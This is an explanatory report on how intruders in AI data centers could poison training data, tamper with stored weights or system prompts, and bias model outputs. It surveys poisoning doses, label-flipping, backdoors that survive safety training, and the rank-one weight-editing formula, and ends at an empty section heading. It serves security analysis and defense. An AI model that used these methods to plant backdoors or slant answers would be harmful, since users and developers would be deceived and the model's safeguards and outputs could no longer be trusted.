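# Data poisoning and output biasing of AI models through intrusion into the data centers that host them

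## What in an AI data center could an intruder change?

An AI data center is a building designed for training or running AI models, with servers, storage, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report from the think tank New America, distinguishes training centers, which process large amounts of data to produce a model, from inference centers, which run the finished model for users.

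A model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights. An intruder who can write to a data center's machines could interfere in several ways. Data poisoning means changing the data a model trains on so that it learns something the attacker wants. Weight tampering means changing the weights after training. Journalists often call this poisoning too, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls it "model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Output biasing means shifting a model's answers in a chosen direction while it otherwise seems to work normally. An attacker can do this by poisoning the training data, tampering with the weights, or altering only the software around the model.

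All of these are attacks on integrity, which means that data, weights and software are as their owner approved them. Security engineers also consider confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what is secret) and availability (the system is running when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity gets the least attention of the three in AI. Companies already work hard on availability because an outage immediately costs them revenue. For confidentiality, there is at least a detailed report on weight theft by the research organization RAND, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats and defines levels of protection.

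### From training data to an answer

To train a language model, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and code. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cleaning programs filter the text, split it into tokens and write the result to a storage cluster. Later the developer adds a much smaller set of curated material, such as sample conversations and people's judgments of which of two replies is better. The collection and filtering programs, the engineers who run them and the storage system's administrators can write to all these files. Changing a file before the training run reads it changes what the model learns.

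Anyone can try to poison training data without a break-in by putting text on the public web. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or ends up in the training set. Curated training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. An intruder could also bypass the filter by adding text to storage after it has run, or replace the filtering program with a less strict one.

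During the training run, large numbers of GPUs (the parallel processors that do the arithmetic) repeatedly process a batch of text, predict each next token, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the sample conversations, trains a separate reward model to predict people's judgments, and adjusts the main model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. An intruder at this stage could change the training code, its settings, the outside libraries it depends on, the reward model, or the partly trained weights in memory. The project's researchers, the job-scheduling software, and the machines' administrators can write to most of these. A small edit to the scoring would affect every later update. If the reward model gave higher scores to replies that favored one vendor's products, the main model would probably drift that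 way even with no bad text in the data. Checking for this is hard because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change constantly by design, so there is no fixed reference to compare them with.

Training software periodically saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. The last checkpoint is the finished model. If it has a trillion weights at one or two bytes each, the file takes up one or two terabytes. The training job can write to this file, and so can anyone whose account has write permission on that storage. An intruder with that access could edit some of the weights or replace the whole file, and every copy made afterwards would carry the change. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about edits, because zeroed or randomly disturbed weights leave visible traces and a jump in measured error. They worry more about a "model swap", in which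 the attacker prepares a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. But their reasoning about edits applies only to crude ones, since carefully chosen changes need not cause a jump in error.

After training, release software often converts the model's weights to a more compact number format, splits them into pieces that fit the GPUs, and copies them to the inference servers, which load the model and answer users' requests. This legitimate conversion changes the file, so a digital fingerprint of the original checkpoint no longer matches what the servers use, and someone has to take and approve a new one. An intruder in the release software could alter the model at this point while the developer's master copy stayed clean. There are also many copies to protect. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available through services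 hosted by cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are presumably stored on several companies' hardware.

When an inference server starts, it reads the weights from disk into GPU memory, where they can stay for days. The serving program, the GPU's driver and the operating system can all write to that memory. Electrical disturbance can also flip a bit without any program writing to it. A change in memory affects only that server's answers and disappears when the server reloads the model. The file on disk stays correct, so checking the file won't reveal the change.

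Most products also put a system prompt in front of every conversation. It sets out in ordinary language the model's role and what it should avoid, and is typically stored in a configuration file or database that the product's developers and administrators can edit. The model receives the operator's instructions and the user's words as one stream of tokens, and NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. An intruder with no knowledge of machine learning could add a sentence favoring some company or government, and it could take effect for every user at the next request. Banerjee and Aarne mention a worse case, in which the altered prompt contains the signal that triggers hidden behavior already in the model.

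The user's request reaches the model through a gateway, which checks the account and picks a server. In many products, software also looks up documents and adds them to the request, so anyone who can edit those documents can steer the answer. The model then computes probabilities for the next token and the serving software picks one, repeating until the reply is complete. The reply passes through safety filters and the gateway on its way back to the user. An intruder who controlled either could reword it, and examining the model's weights would not reveal the change.

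### What the attacker might want

The crudest aim is to make a model less accurate, slower, or less reliable, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. Sabotage requires little of the attacker, since random damage is enough, but routine performance tests tend to reveal it.

Biasing answers takes more precision, because the model has to stay good at everything else. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least concerning way to turn a model to an attacker's purposes, because evaluators can find a consistent slant by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. But testers would find a slant toward one supplier of medical equipment, or on one border dispute, only if they thought to ask about it. They would also have to test the affected copy, since a biased system prompt at one cloud company would not affect the developer's own tests. Banerjee and Aarne point out another difficulty,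 which is that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. The model passes its tests because the testers do not know the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that recognizes a government project from context and inserts subtle flaws into the code.

An intruder may instead aim to weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons, and add filters around them. NIST lists getting around these restrictions as a separate attacker goal, "misuse enablement". This benefits whoever sends the forbidden requests, and the answers ordinary users get could stay the same.

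### Levels of access

How much of this an intruder could do depends on the kind of access.

| Access | Who normally has it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Anyone who sends requests to a model or rents computing time | Their own requests and programs; ratings of replies, which may enter later training |
| Administrator | Staff who manage storage, servers and releases | Training files, checkpoints, release software, system prompts, gateways |
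| Firmware | Staff and suppliers who maintain the built-in software of boards, GPUs and network cards | The operating system as it starts, and through it most of what runs on the machine |
| Physical | Technicians, guards, the landlord's staff | Drives, cables, memory modules, the chips themselves |

Even an ordinary customer has some influence. Banerjee and Aarne describe users who prompt a model to give slanted replies and then give those replies a thumbs-up, hoping the developer will train on the ratings. A customer who rents part of a machine may also be a co-tenant, whose programs run on the same physical hardware as someone else's model.

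Privileged access means control of a machine's operating system, firmware or management hardware. One example of management hardware is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside a server that lets staff manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off. An intruder who controls it operates below the operating system, where ordinary security software has limited visibility.

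Physical access is not necessarily the most powerful kind of access in the table. A technician at the rack may face encrypted drives and have no account on any system, while someone on another continent with a stolen administrator's password might overwrite a checkpoint in minutes.

The people with these kinds of access often work for different companies. According to Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers, Meta owns and uses its Prometheus site, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and uses it alongside Cursor and Anthropic. Specialist GPU clouds add another party. Nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave's cloud, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The newsletter measuredai reports in *Neoclouds* that CoreWeave had 49 data centers at the end of March 2026 and leased essentially all of them. A colocation landlord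 provides space, power and cooling, and the tenant is responsible for the computers. Under such a lease, the landlord's staff may have keys to the building, the cloud company maintains the machines and their firmware, and the developer is responsible for the weights. A promise of integrity from the developer alone therefore covers only part of the system.

Research on these attacks also tends to leave out how the attacker gains access. NIST explicitly leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Studies of machine-learning attacks often assume an attacker who can already write to the data or the weights, and examine what happens next. Findings about what an attacker can do with that access are weak evidence about how they could get it, and vice versa.

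### Stealing a model and altering it

Public discussion of AI data centers tends to conflate theft with tampering. For example, Lee writes in the report's executive summary that once intruders have exfiltrated (copied out) models, "hackers can create vulnerabilities in AI models and bias outputs". Lee repeats the point in the introduction and the chapter on threats.

A thief who steals a model's weights can retrain the stolen copy to do almost anything. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can already be trained to covertly serve a particular person or state, and that these loyalties can evade tests of the model's behavior. Nothing suggests that stolen weights would be harder to retrain. But the theft doesn't change the model on the developer's servers, so its users get the same kind of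 answers as before. To change those answers, the thief has to write changes to the checkpoint, the memory, the prompt or the gateway.

The other possibility is that people adopt the altered copy, perhaps as a free download or through a cheap service built on it. NIST warns of maliciously prepared models from third parties and notes that backdoors in them can survive later fine-tuning and safety training. But this is a different danger with different victims, and better write protection in the original data center would not protect them.

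Elsewhere, Lee's report correctly lists "model stealing" and "model poisoning" as separate model-level threats, of which only the second involves modifying a model's parameters. The problem is the sentence that treats one as a consequence of the other.

Lee footnotes the claim in two of the three places it appears, both times citing the same case study by Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring instruments. Keysight mentions the harm that could follow if an adversary "can extract and manipulate a model", but the case study describes only how a model could be extracted.

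The experiment behind it is narrower still. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) worked on Google's Edge TPU, a chip of about two watts for small devices, mounted on a development board. They took off the cooling fan and heat sink, held a probe over the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it ran image-recognition models. They then worked out each model one layer at a time, generating the signal that each of 5,530 possible configurations would produce on the same board and looking for the best match. This took about three hours a layer, or roughly 225 hours for ResNet-50, a well-known image model with 75 layers by their count. The method also assumes that the attacker can run other models on the device and set some of the target's weights to zero to find out which layers feed which. Setting those weights to zero is a measuring step on a board the attacker already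 holds, and the experiment did not change the answers any user received.

Kurian and colleagues recovered the model's architecture, meaning the type, size and settings of each layer. They did not recover the weights, and they list this first among the limitations of their work. The most widely repeated figure, 99.91 percent accuracy, refers to how well they identified the layer settings. The press release from NC State, the team's university, presented it as the accuracy with which the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model". Keysight writes of inferring "AI model parameters", and Lee goes further, writing that attackers who infer a model's parameters in effect exfiltrate the model. In this field, "parameters" normally means the weights. The study is good evidence that someone holding a probe over a small chip can learn the design of the model it runs, but it has no bearing on whether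 an intruder can bias a model in a data center.

Theft and alteration would also look different to a defender. Copying out a terabyte of weights creates conspicuous outgoing traffic, and a limit on outgoing data is a sensible guard against it. That limit would not stop an intruder from adding a sentence to a system prompt, which takes only a few hundred bytes of incoming data.

Theft still matters to integrity, because a stolen copy of a model helps an attacker prepare. NIST describes the extraction of a model as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger attacks than one who can only send requests. Knowing the architecture alone, which is all the Edge TPU experiment reveals, also helps somewhat. According to SciTechDaily, Aydin Aysu, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that outsiders can examine a leaked model for weaknesses.

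An attacker with a stolen copy of the model's weights could search for inputs that defeat the safeguards without a provider watching for suspicious requests. They could also test alterations on the copy and discard any that the usual tests reveal. If they planned to swap the model, a replacement built from the genuine weights would be far more convincing because it would match the original on nearly everything. This preparation shortens the time the attacker later needs inside the data center and lowers the chance that anyone notices, but they would still need write access. If the data center serves an open-weight model, the attacker can prepare on a freely downloaded copy instead of stealing one.

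## Can an intruder poison the data a model learns from?

The amount of text an intruder must plant in the training files to change a model's behavior varies enormously with the behavior the intruder wants. Whether the change lasts through the rest of training also depends on the behavior. Published experiments cover only a handful of behaviors, mostly in models much smaller than commercial ones.

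### How a few examples teach a narrow behavior

After each batch of text, the training program averages the changes that each document would make to the model's weights, and many of those changes cancel out. Millions of documents mention the weather and continue in different ways, so a few hundred more would make no visible difference to what the model writes about it.

Suppose an attacker plants documents containing a string of characters that occurs nowhere else in the training data, and the same kind of text follows the string every time. Each planted document changes the model slightly, and no ordinary document counteracts the change. These small effects add up until the string triggers that kind of text. Standard tests don't contain the string, so the model's scores stay the same.

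Even poison without a trigger does little damage to average performance at low doses. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, explain why in an idealized case. Training brings the model to a minimum of the error on clean text, where small changes to the weights barely affect that error. If poison makes up a fraction ε of the data, it shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε and raises the error on clean text in proportion to ε². Poison at one part in a thousand would then raise the error by about a millionth, times some constant. In the language models they trained, the damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the square law is only a rough guide.

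### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1 percent in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Larger models train on more text, so poisoning the same share takes more planted documents, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. These documents were meant to teach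 the model to write nonsense after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. Counting repeats and some runs with half or double the clean data, they trained 72 models.

The study measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a piece of text is to a language model. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken output. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

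The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or around two megabytes of plain text. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of that, about one token in 620,000. They made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, a share about 20 times larger, but the effect was about the same.

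Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well the attack worked with a given number of poisoned examples.

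Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior a backdoor could teach a model, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their largest training run was also small by commercial standards. In the 11-trillion-token dataset that NIST mentions, 250 documents would make up 0.000004 percent of the data, but the experiment did not test whether that many would still be enough in a dataset anywhere near that size.

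### Why clean data does not wash the poison out

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned ones can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a certain first name. The lists contained no German words, though such output can carry faint statistical traces of the model that wrote it. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, kept answering in English. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

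Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the task (continuing a list) and the name always occur together. Training can't tell which of them goes with German, and attaching it to the task takes the smaller adjustment. In ordinary conversation nobody asks for number lists, so nothing shows. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name to account for it. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for *L*, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation:

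*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constant *a* represents how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task, and *c* how hard it is to attach it to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76.

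*L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*p*), however large *n* becomes. With only 100 poisoned examples, that limit is 0.06. This would explain why the attack needs a minimum number of examples and why more clean data doesn't raise that number. The formula leaves out much of real training, and it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works with no clean data. Whatever the formula's limits, the experiment shows that inspecting a dataset can miss the attack, since neither reading the 5,000 lists nor training a test model on them alone would have revealed it.

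### Small datasets, influential examples

The datasets shrink from one stage of training to the next. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a complete training pipeline for small models that operate a computer's command line. Pretraining used 100 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, and preference training used 9,369 pairs of replies. The last stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, used 200 tasks. Commercial datasets are larger but probably also shrink from stage to stage.

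A single example matters more in the later stages of training because there are fewer other examples, the model usually trains on each one several times, and less training follows that might overwrite its effect. Hu and colleagues trained their models once on the pretraining text and five times on the fine-tuning examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make models with 1 to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests after a trigger, whether the full set held 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

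An intruder could also poison preference data by flipping labels, without writing any text. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes each record as a prompt, two candidate replies and a label marking the better one. Suppose the model gives probability *P* to the correct label. Training on that label pushes the weights toward the better reply with a force of 1 − *P*, which is close to zero once the model has learned the pair. Training on the flipped label pushes the other way with a force of *P*. Flipping the label therefore always changes the push by 1, so even a pair that would hardly have affected the model now pushes it strongly in the wrong direction. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a version of this for reward models, but cautions that the effect on the main model depends on the next stage of training.

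Estimates of how much preference data an attacker needs differ widely. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the data failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned or 0.3 percent of the labels flipped. In a set of 9,369 pairs, these percentages equal about 470, 47 and 28 pairs. The training method probably explains some of the gap, since the 0.5 percent figure comes from a technique that trains the main model directly on the labels, without a reward model. The kind of tampering also matters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) mentions a proof that an attacker who can only add new pairs may need a great many, while one who can choose which existing labels to flip may need few. Flipping existing labels requires write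 access to the file or a corrupt annotator.

### Behaviors harder to teach than gibberish

Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that their models would run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, or roughly half a million short documents, the model with 4 billion weights ran the command on 51 percent of single tries. On 92.7 percent of prompts, it ran the command at least once in 32 tries. It averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than fake conversations that demonstrated it, which reached only 3.2 percent. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no telltale format.

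With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every model size tested. The number needed also did not look constant across models. In tests with a different trigger, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 20.8 percent in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 0.8 percent in one with 4 billion, which had trained on more text. These results are weak evidence against a constant number, because they came from single runs and results elsewhere in the study varied a lot between repeats, but they are better evidence that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

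In fine-tuning, an attack's success seems to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs meant to teach a model to make hidden calls to an outside tool. Every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even when those examples made up nearly half the data.

| Behavior | Stage and model size | Too few | Enough | Source |
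|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion weights | 100 documents | 250 documents | Souly and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's command | Pretraining, 4 billion | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents | Hu and colleagues |
| Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, 1 to 8 billion | Under about 50 examples | Over about 50 examples | *The 'Sure' Trap* |
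| Answering in German, through number lists | Fine-tuning, 8 billion | Under about 500 examples | About 500 examples | Clarke and colleagues |
| Hidden tool calls | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Under 750 examples | About 1,000 examples | *SilentCall* |

An intruder who wants to bias answers may not need a trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted conversations that always favored one product over a rival, such as one brand of printer, or that got a fact wrong. The resulting models leaned toward the planted answer for anyone who asked. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did the same for pairs of companies such as Boeing and Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.001 percent of tokens raised the rate at which the raw model preferred the promoted company from 52.5 to 63.7 percent. The poison amounted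 to about 520,000 tokens, not much more than Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports instilling targeted social biases through harmless-looking stories and code, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

Evidence from larger models comes from fine-tuning. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues found that a model with 72 billion weights learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. The 2026 pretraining experiments used smaller models, with up to 4 billion weights in Hu and colleagues' study and up to 1.3 billion in Graf and colleagues'.

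### Through the web or from inside storage

An outsider has to put text where a crawler will find it and a filter will keep it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public set of captioned images, for about $60. Such datasets list web addresses without storing the content, so an attacker can buy addresses whose owners have let them lapse. Zhang and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits to Wikipedia could poison 0.27 percent of one open training set. But Wikipedia's share varies widely between datasets, and Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in a newer one, Dolma 3.

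Researchers tested whether an attacker could poison training data through comment sections by following simulated comments through each step of a real data pipeline. About 3.4 percent of crawled pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9 percent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training set. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

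That estimate combines two findings that may not apply to the same kind of poison. The 250-document result is for gibberish, which is the easiest kind to filter, whereas Graf and colleagues tracked fluent questions and answers. They also tested having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the biased claims.

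An intruder who writes to storage after the filters have run avoids this problem, because even gibberish would go straight into training. The advantage grows with the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues' dose of 0.1 percent, applied to a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, is 11 billion tokens, which an intruder could write as some 40 or 50 gigabytes of files. At a 0.13 percent inclusion rate, an outsider would have to post more than 8 trillion tokens of comments, nearly as much text as the whole dataset.

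An intruder with storage access may also reach the private fine-tuning and preference files, and has some control over when the model trains on the poisoned data, which an outsider can't choose. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their German-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Less clean training follows poison that enters near the end, so its effect has less time to fade. The small files that a developer uses last therefore deserve the closest guarding, and their size makes them the easiest to check.

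An intruder risks leaving more evidence than an outsider, who leaves only the text itself on the developer's machines. Storage systems can log which account changed a file and when, and the changed file no longer matches a hash, or digital fingerprint, taken earlier. The intruder must also change the file before the training run reads it. Once the model is finished, poisoning its training data affects only later models that reuse the data, and altering the finished model requires editing its weights.

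### Does later training remove the behavior?

Whatever an intruder plants might survive the training that follows pretraining, in which the developer teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The best-known early evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into language models, including one that made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and found that the backdoors persisted after safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to correct it, may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

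Zhang and colleagues objected that Hubinger's team had used large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and doubted that an attacker would realistically have access at that point. The objection is fair for an attacker who works through the web, but much weaker for an intruder in the storage system, who may be able to write to the files used for that later training.

When Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining instead, gibberish, leaking of private prompts and biased beliefs all survived fine-tuning and preference training, but a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals did not. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, fine-tuning cut the bias caused by the heaviest poisoning from 19 percentage points to 2.6, and larger models retained less of it than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with model size. Their command backdoor was strongest in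 the largest model and survived all later training, with a success rate of 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end.

The difference may lie in what the later training covers. Fine-tuning data includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could plausibly remove a crude preference for one company, but nothing about what to do when a particular file path appears. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach a model to use tools without correcting a false "fact" it learned earlier. But all these models are small, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what happens in a commercial one.

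In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on coding models whose backdoors initially worked every time. Harmless fine-tuning reduced the success rate to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. A backdoor designed to survive later training kept a 76 percent success rate in a model where the ordinary version kept 20 percent.

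Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor planted through poisoned data. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, one of them Anthropic's commercial Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they would sometimes consult an outside tool under the attacker's control. The tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts, and clean reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The backdoor's success rate rose from at most 0.2 percent to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on new ones. The tool's replies could also instill brand preferences that remained when the model no longer called it. Blocking the training cluster's connections to unknown services should stop this version of the attack. Testing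 the model just before reinforcement learning probably would not reveal it, because the backdoor almost never worked at that point.

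## Can an intruder bias a model by editing its stored weights?

An intruder who can overwrite a finished checkpoint can bias the model if the inference servers load the altered file. Researchers have altered finished models to make them criticize a chosen topic, misclassify marked inputs or stop refusing harmful requests, sometimes with no measurable loss on standard tests. But in all the 2026 experiments described here, the researchers assumed that the victim would load the altered file.

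### Retraining a copy or calculating the change

An attacker can alter a checkpoint in two ways. In brief retraining, they fine-tune the model for a short time on examples of the behavior they want. In direct editing, they work out which weights to change and by how much, then write the new values without a training run.

Both methods need write access to the file only at the end, to replace it, because the attacker can compute the new weights elsewhere on a stolen or downloaded copy. The new file must have the layout that the serving software requires, or it won't load.

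Retraining takes less knowledge of how models work, because the training process itself finds the weights to change. It requires example replies, which another language model can write, and some GPU time. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) retrained a small part of a 176-billion-weight model in only a few hours on a single data-center GPU.

Direct editing can take almost no computing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in about two seconds on one GPU. However, an intruder would need to know where the model stores what they want to change.

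### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues developed their method, rank-one model editing, to study how language models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name, so that it usually stopped giving the right answer, and restored the original internal values one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective values, apart from those right before the answer, were in the middle layers at the last token of the name. The feed-forward blocks there, which process each token separately, seemed to work like a lookup table that takes in a representation of the subject and outputs what the model has learned about it.

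Each block contains a matrix, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The vector that goes in is called the key, and the one that comes out is the value. To replace one association, the method changes the matrix like this:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *W* is the original matrix and *W*′ is the edited one.
- *k* is the key that the model produces when it reads the subject's name.
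- *v* is the value that would make the model state the new fact. A short search finds it.
- *Wk* is the value that the original matrix gives for *k*, so *v* − *Wk* is the correction needed.
- *C* is a matrix that summarizes which keys occur in ordinary text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 keys that the model produced while reading Wikipedia.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

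Multiplying the column *v* − *Wk* by the row (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ gives a matrix of the same shape as *W*. All its columns are multiples of the same vector, which is what "rank-one" means. The edit may change every number in *W*, but two vectors are enough to describe it. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that *W*′*k* equals *v* exactly.

For any other input *x*, the output changes by the same correction, multiplied by (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*x* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*). The output doesn't change if *x* is perpendicular to *C*⁻¹*k*. The formula uses *C*⁻¹*k* instead of *k* to reduce the change along directions in which ordinary keys have large components. Of all the changes to *W* that produce the new association, this one disturbs the old associations least, measured by squared error.

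For example, with two-number vectors, let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). *W* returns (1, 0) for *k*, so the correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). *C*⁻¹*k* is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to *W*, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives *W*′ the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

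For the key (1, 0), *W*′ now returns (0, 1), as intended. For the perpendicular input (0, 1), it still returns (0, 1). An input that partly overlaps with the key, such as (0.6, 0.8), is partly affected. The original matrix returned it unchanged, but *W*′ turns it into (0, 1.4).

### Where edits fail or spill over

In a real model, the keys for related subjects overlap, so an edit to one can affect the others. Meng and colleagues tested this with 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. They also tested related subjects for which the old answer was still correct, such as other organizations based in the same city. The model gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4 percent of these cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit.

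Retraining one layer on the false statement alone affected related subjects much more, and the figure for them fell to 40.4 percent. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the figure fell from 83.0 to 10.3 percent with this retraining, but only to 78.9 percent with the rank-one edit. This retraining was crude, though, and an attacker could also include examples of related subjects that should stay the same.

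The edits also changed related text in ways that the percentages don't measure. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower stood across from St. Peter's Basilica, the kind of consistent detail that a convincing lie would need. But after an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote, implausibly, that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Volunteers who compared samples also found text from the edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models altered by a restrained form of retraining.

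These edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" does not change its answer to "Which landmark is Seattle known for?", so an intruder needs at least two edits to make the lie consistent.

The method suits a narrow falsehood better than a general slant, for which retraining is the more natural tool. A bias against a politician shows up in the tone and emphasis of thousands of replies, and probably no single key represents them all. Meng and colleagues tested only factual associations, though they warned that others could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. Later, *CounterMoral* (2026) tried the method on moral judgments, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tried it on a language model with a different architecture.

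### How strongly retraining can slant a model

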